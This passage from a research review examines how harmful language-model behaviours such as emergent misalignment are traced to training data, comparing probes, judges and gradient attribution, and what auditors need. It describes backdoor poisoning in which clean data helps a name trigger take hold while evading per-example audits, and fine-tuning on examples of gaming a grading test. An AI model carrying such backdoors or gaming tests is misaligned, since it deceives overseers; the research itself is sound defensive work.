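| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 6.14% |
| Probe | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 0.00% |

The judge did better because bad financial advice is easy to recognize among ordinary conversations. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, every example was bad advice, so recognizing it didn't help much.

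None of the methods worked well on most ordinary assistant behaviors. The same team tried to stop a model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top-ranked 10% of documents had no effect. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviors. The model may have already learned to act like an assistant in earlier training, so that almost any fine-tuning data brings the behaviors out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible for them.

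Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a harmful behavior that was not deliberately introduced. After a training stage on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest and repeating the stage reduced harmful responses by 63%. This reduction was larger than those achieved with a judge or an adapted version of LESS, which compares gradients. For the smallest removals, the probe did worse than both.

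Once built, the probe took about 12 H100-hours to run, while the gradient method took 128 and the judge cost $500 in fees. The probe also led to an understandable cause. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Simple methods can also perform best on real data that contains few harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on human-written conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method they tried. They also cite work in which BM25, a standard measure of word overlap, matched or beat influence methods at finding the text that taught a model a fact.

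Gradient methods seem worth the compute when the examples all look similarly harmful, when none looks harmful, or when the behavior shows up on topics far from the subject of the training data. A developer can reasonably try a judge and a probe first, then compare them with gradient scores by retraining on a small part of the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also calls for comparisons at matched compute, and argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation. So far, though, the probe has given a clearer explanation than influence scores.

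### Looking further back than fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful character that the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of this character. They found directions in four open models' activations that could cause misalignment, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these directions. This method uses no gradients. Many of the top documents described villains, domination or manipulation.

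Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the team reformatted them as answers to prompts. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, fine-tuning on these made up to 10.42% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 3.96% for similar material based on random documents. Both the content of the documents and the form it takes therefore affect misalignment.

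Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that form matters. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They could also predict, before any fine-tuning, which questions would produce harmful answers. Questions whose activations were closer to those of the training data produced more of them, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Predicting where misalignment will appear this way takes little compute, but it doesn't identify the examples responsible.

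### When harmless data makes poison work

All the influence scores above assume that the effect of a group of examples is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that the effects don't add up this way. Removing the least influential advice made the model more misaligned, as if that advice had been protective, but training on such advice alone still made the model misaligned.

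In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger interaction. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users. The fine-tuned model now answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the clean data had helped create the backdoor.

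The same thing happened with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of gaming a grading test, all under a system prompt that asked it to do so. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples showed gaming and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal prompt.

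Their explanation is that the poisoned data always contain the task and the trigger together. The model can therefore associate the trait with the task of continuing number lists, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the name Michael becomes the better explanation. In their simple regression model, the fraction of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

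$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar their tasks are. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly the training penalty resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger.

We can differentiate this formula to see what attribution would find. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and with $q=1$, $L$ is 0.032 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.760 after adding 100,000 clean ones. Adding up the per-example derivatives for the full mixture gives these predictions:

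| Examples removed | Predicted change in $L$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All the clean ones | −0.009 | −0.729 |
| All the poisoned ones | −0.173 | −0.760 |

With 100,000 clean examples, losing one makes almost no difference because the others still provide the contrast. The sum treats every later removal as equally harmless, but the last few hundred clean examples have a very large effect. Gunn's higher-order terms would barely help, since second-order terms change the first prediction only from −0.009 to −0.017. Small random deletions wouldn't reveal the problem.

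The result also depends on the dataset at which we differentiate. At the poison-only dataset, the total derivative for all the poisoned examples is 0.0003, so an audit of that dataset would find almost nothing. In the full mixture, a poisoned example has about 400 times the influence of a clean one, so attribution could still find the poison. But the measurement would have to include the trigger, which an auditor may not know.

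The regression model doesn't include the optimizer, which also affected the result. In the German experiment with another model, Gemma 3 4B, the backdoor appeared with AdamW but never with plain gradient descent. An attribution formula that assumes plain gradient descent would therefore describe training that didn't create this backdoor.

*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also argues that the effect of harmful examples depends on the dataset's structure and the task's difficulty. The practical test for such interactions is to retrain the model with whole groups of data removed, both separately and together.

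### What an auditor would need

To differentiate through a training run, an outside auditor would need much more than the finished model:

- **The data in order.** This means the exact tokens in every batch, after all filtering, and any weights on the examples. For reinforcement learning, it includes the rollouts and their rewards.
- **Saved training states.** The auditor needs the starting state and regular checkpoints, including Adam's running averages as well as the model's weights.
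- **The optimizer settings at every step.** These include the learning rate, weight decay, stabilizing constants and any limit on the size of gradients, along with changes that engineers made during the run.
- **Deterministic code.** The auditor needs the software versions, random seeds, numerical precision and arrangement of processors that make a rerun produce identical states. Otherwise the developer has to store every state.

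The auditor can also check the records' accuracy by rerunning training from a randomly chosen checkpoint and seeing whether it reproduces the next one exactly. If the records for a whole run are too large, the auditor could first estimate the effects of entire stages to decide which part of training to examine.

Few models come with anything close to this. Quirke and colleagues note that Llama and Qwen, for example, lack intermediate checkpoints. Vetter and colleagues had to use a substitute collection of web pages because the pretraining data of their four models isn't public. Goodfire's study was possible because OLMo 2's developers released the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after preference training.

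Public documentation for commercial models is much less detailed. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of the data for Claude 4, which lists broad categories such as public web pages and data from contractors and from users who opted in. These categories indicate where the data came from, but no one could reconstruct a batch from them.

No laboratory appears to have publicly reported explaining a production model's behavior by differentiating through its training. Anthropic's influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues used the implicit formula. OpenAI's published investigations of sycophancy and goblins relied on comparisons rather than derivatives. Laboratories may do more internally than they publish. Fine-tuning would be the easiest place to start, because its runs are shorter and the developer already has the data, the code and the starting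 checkpoint.
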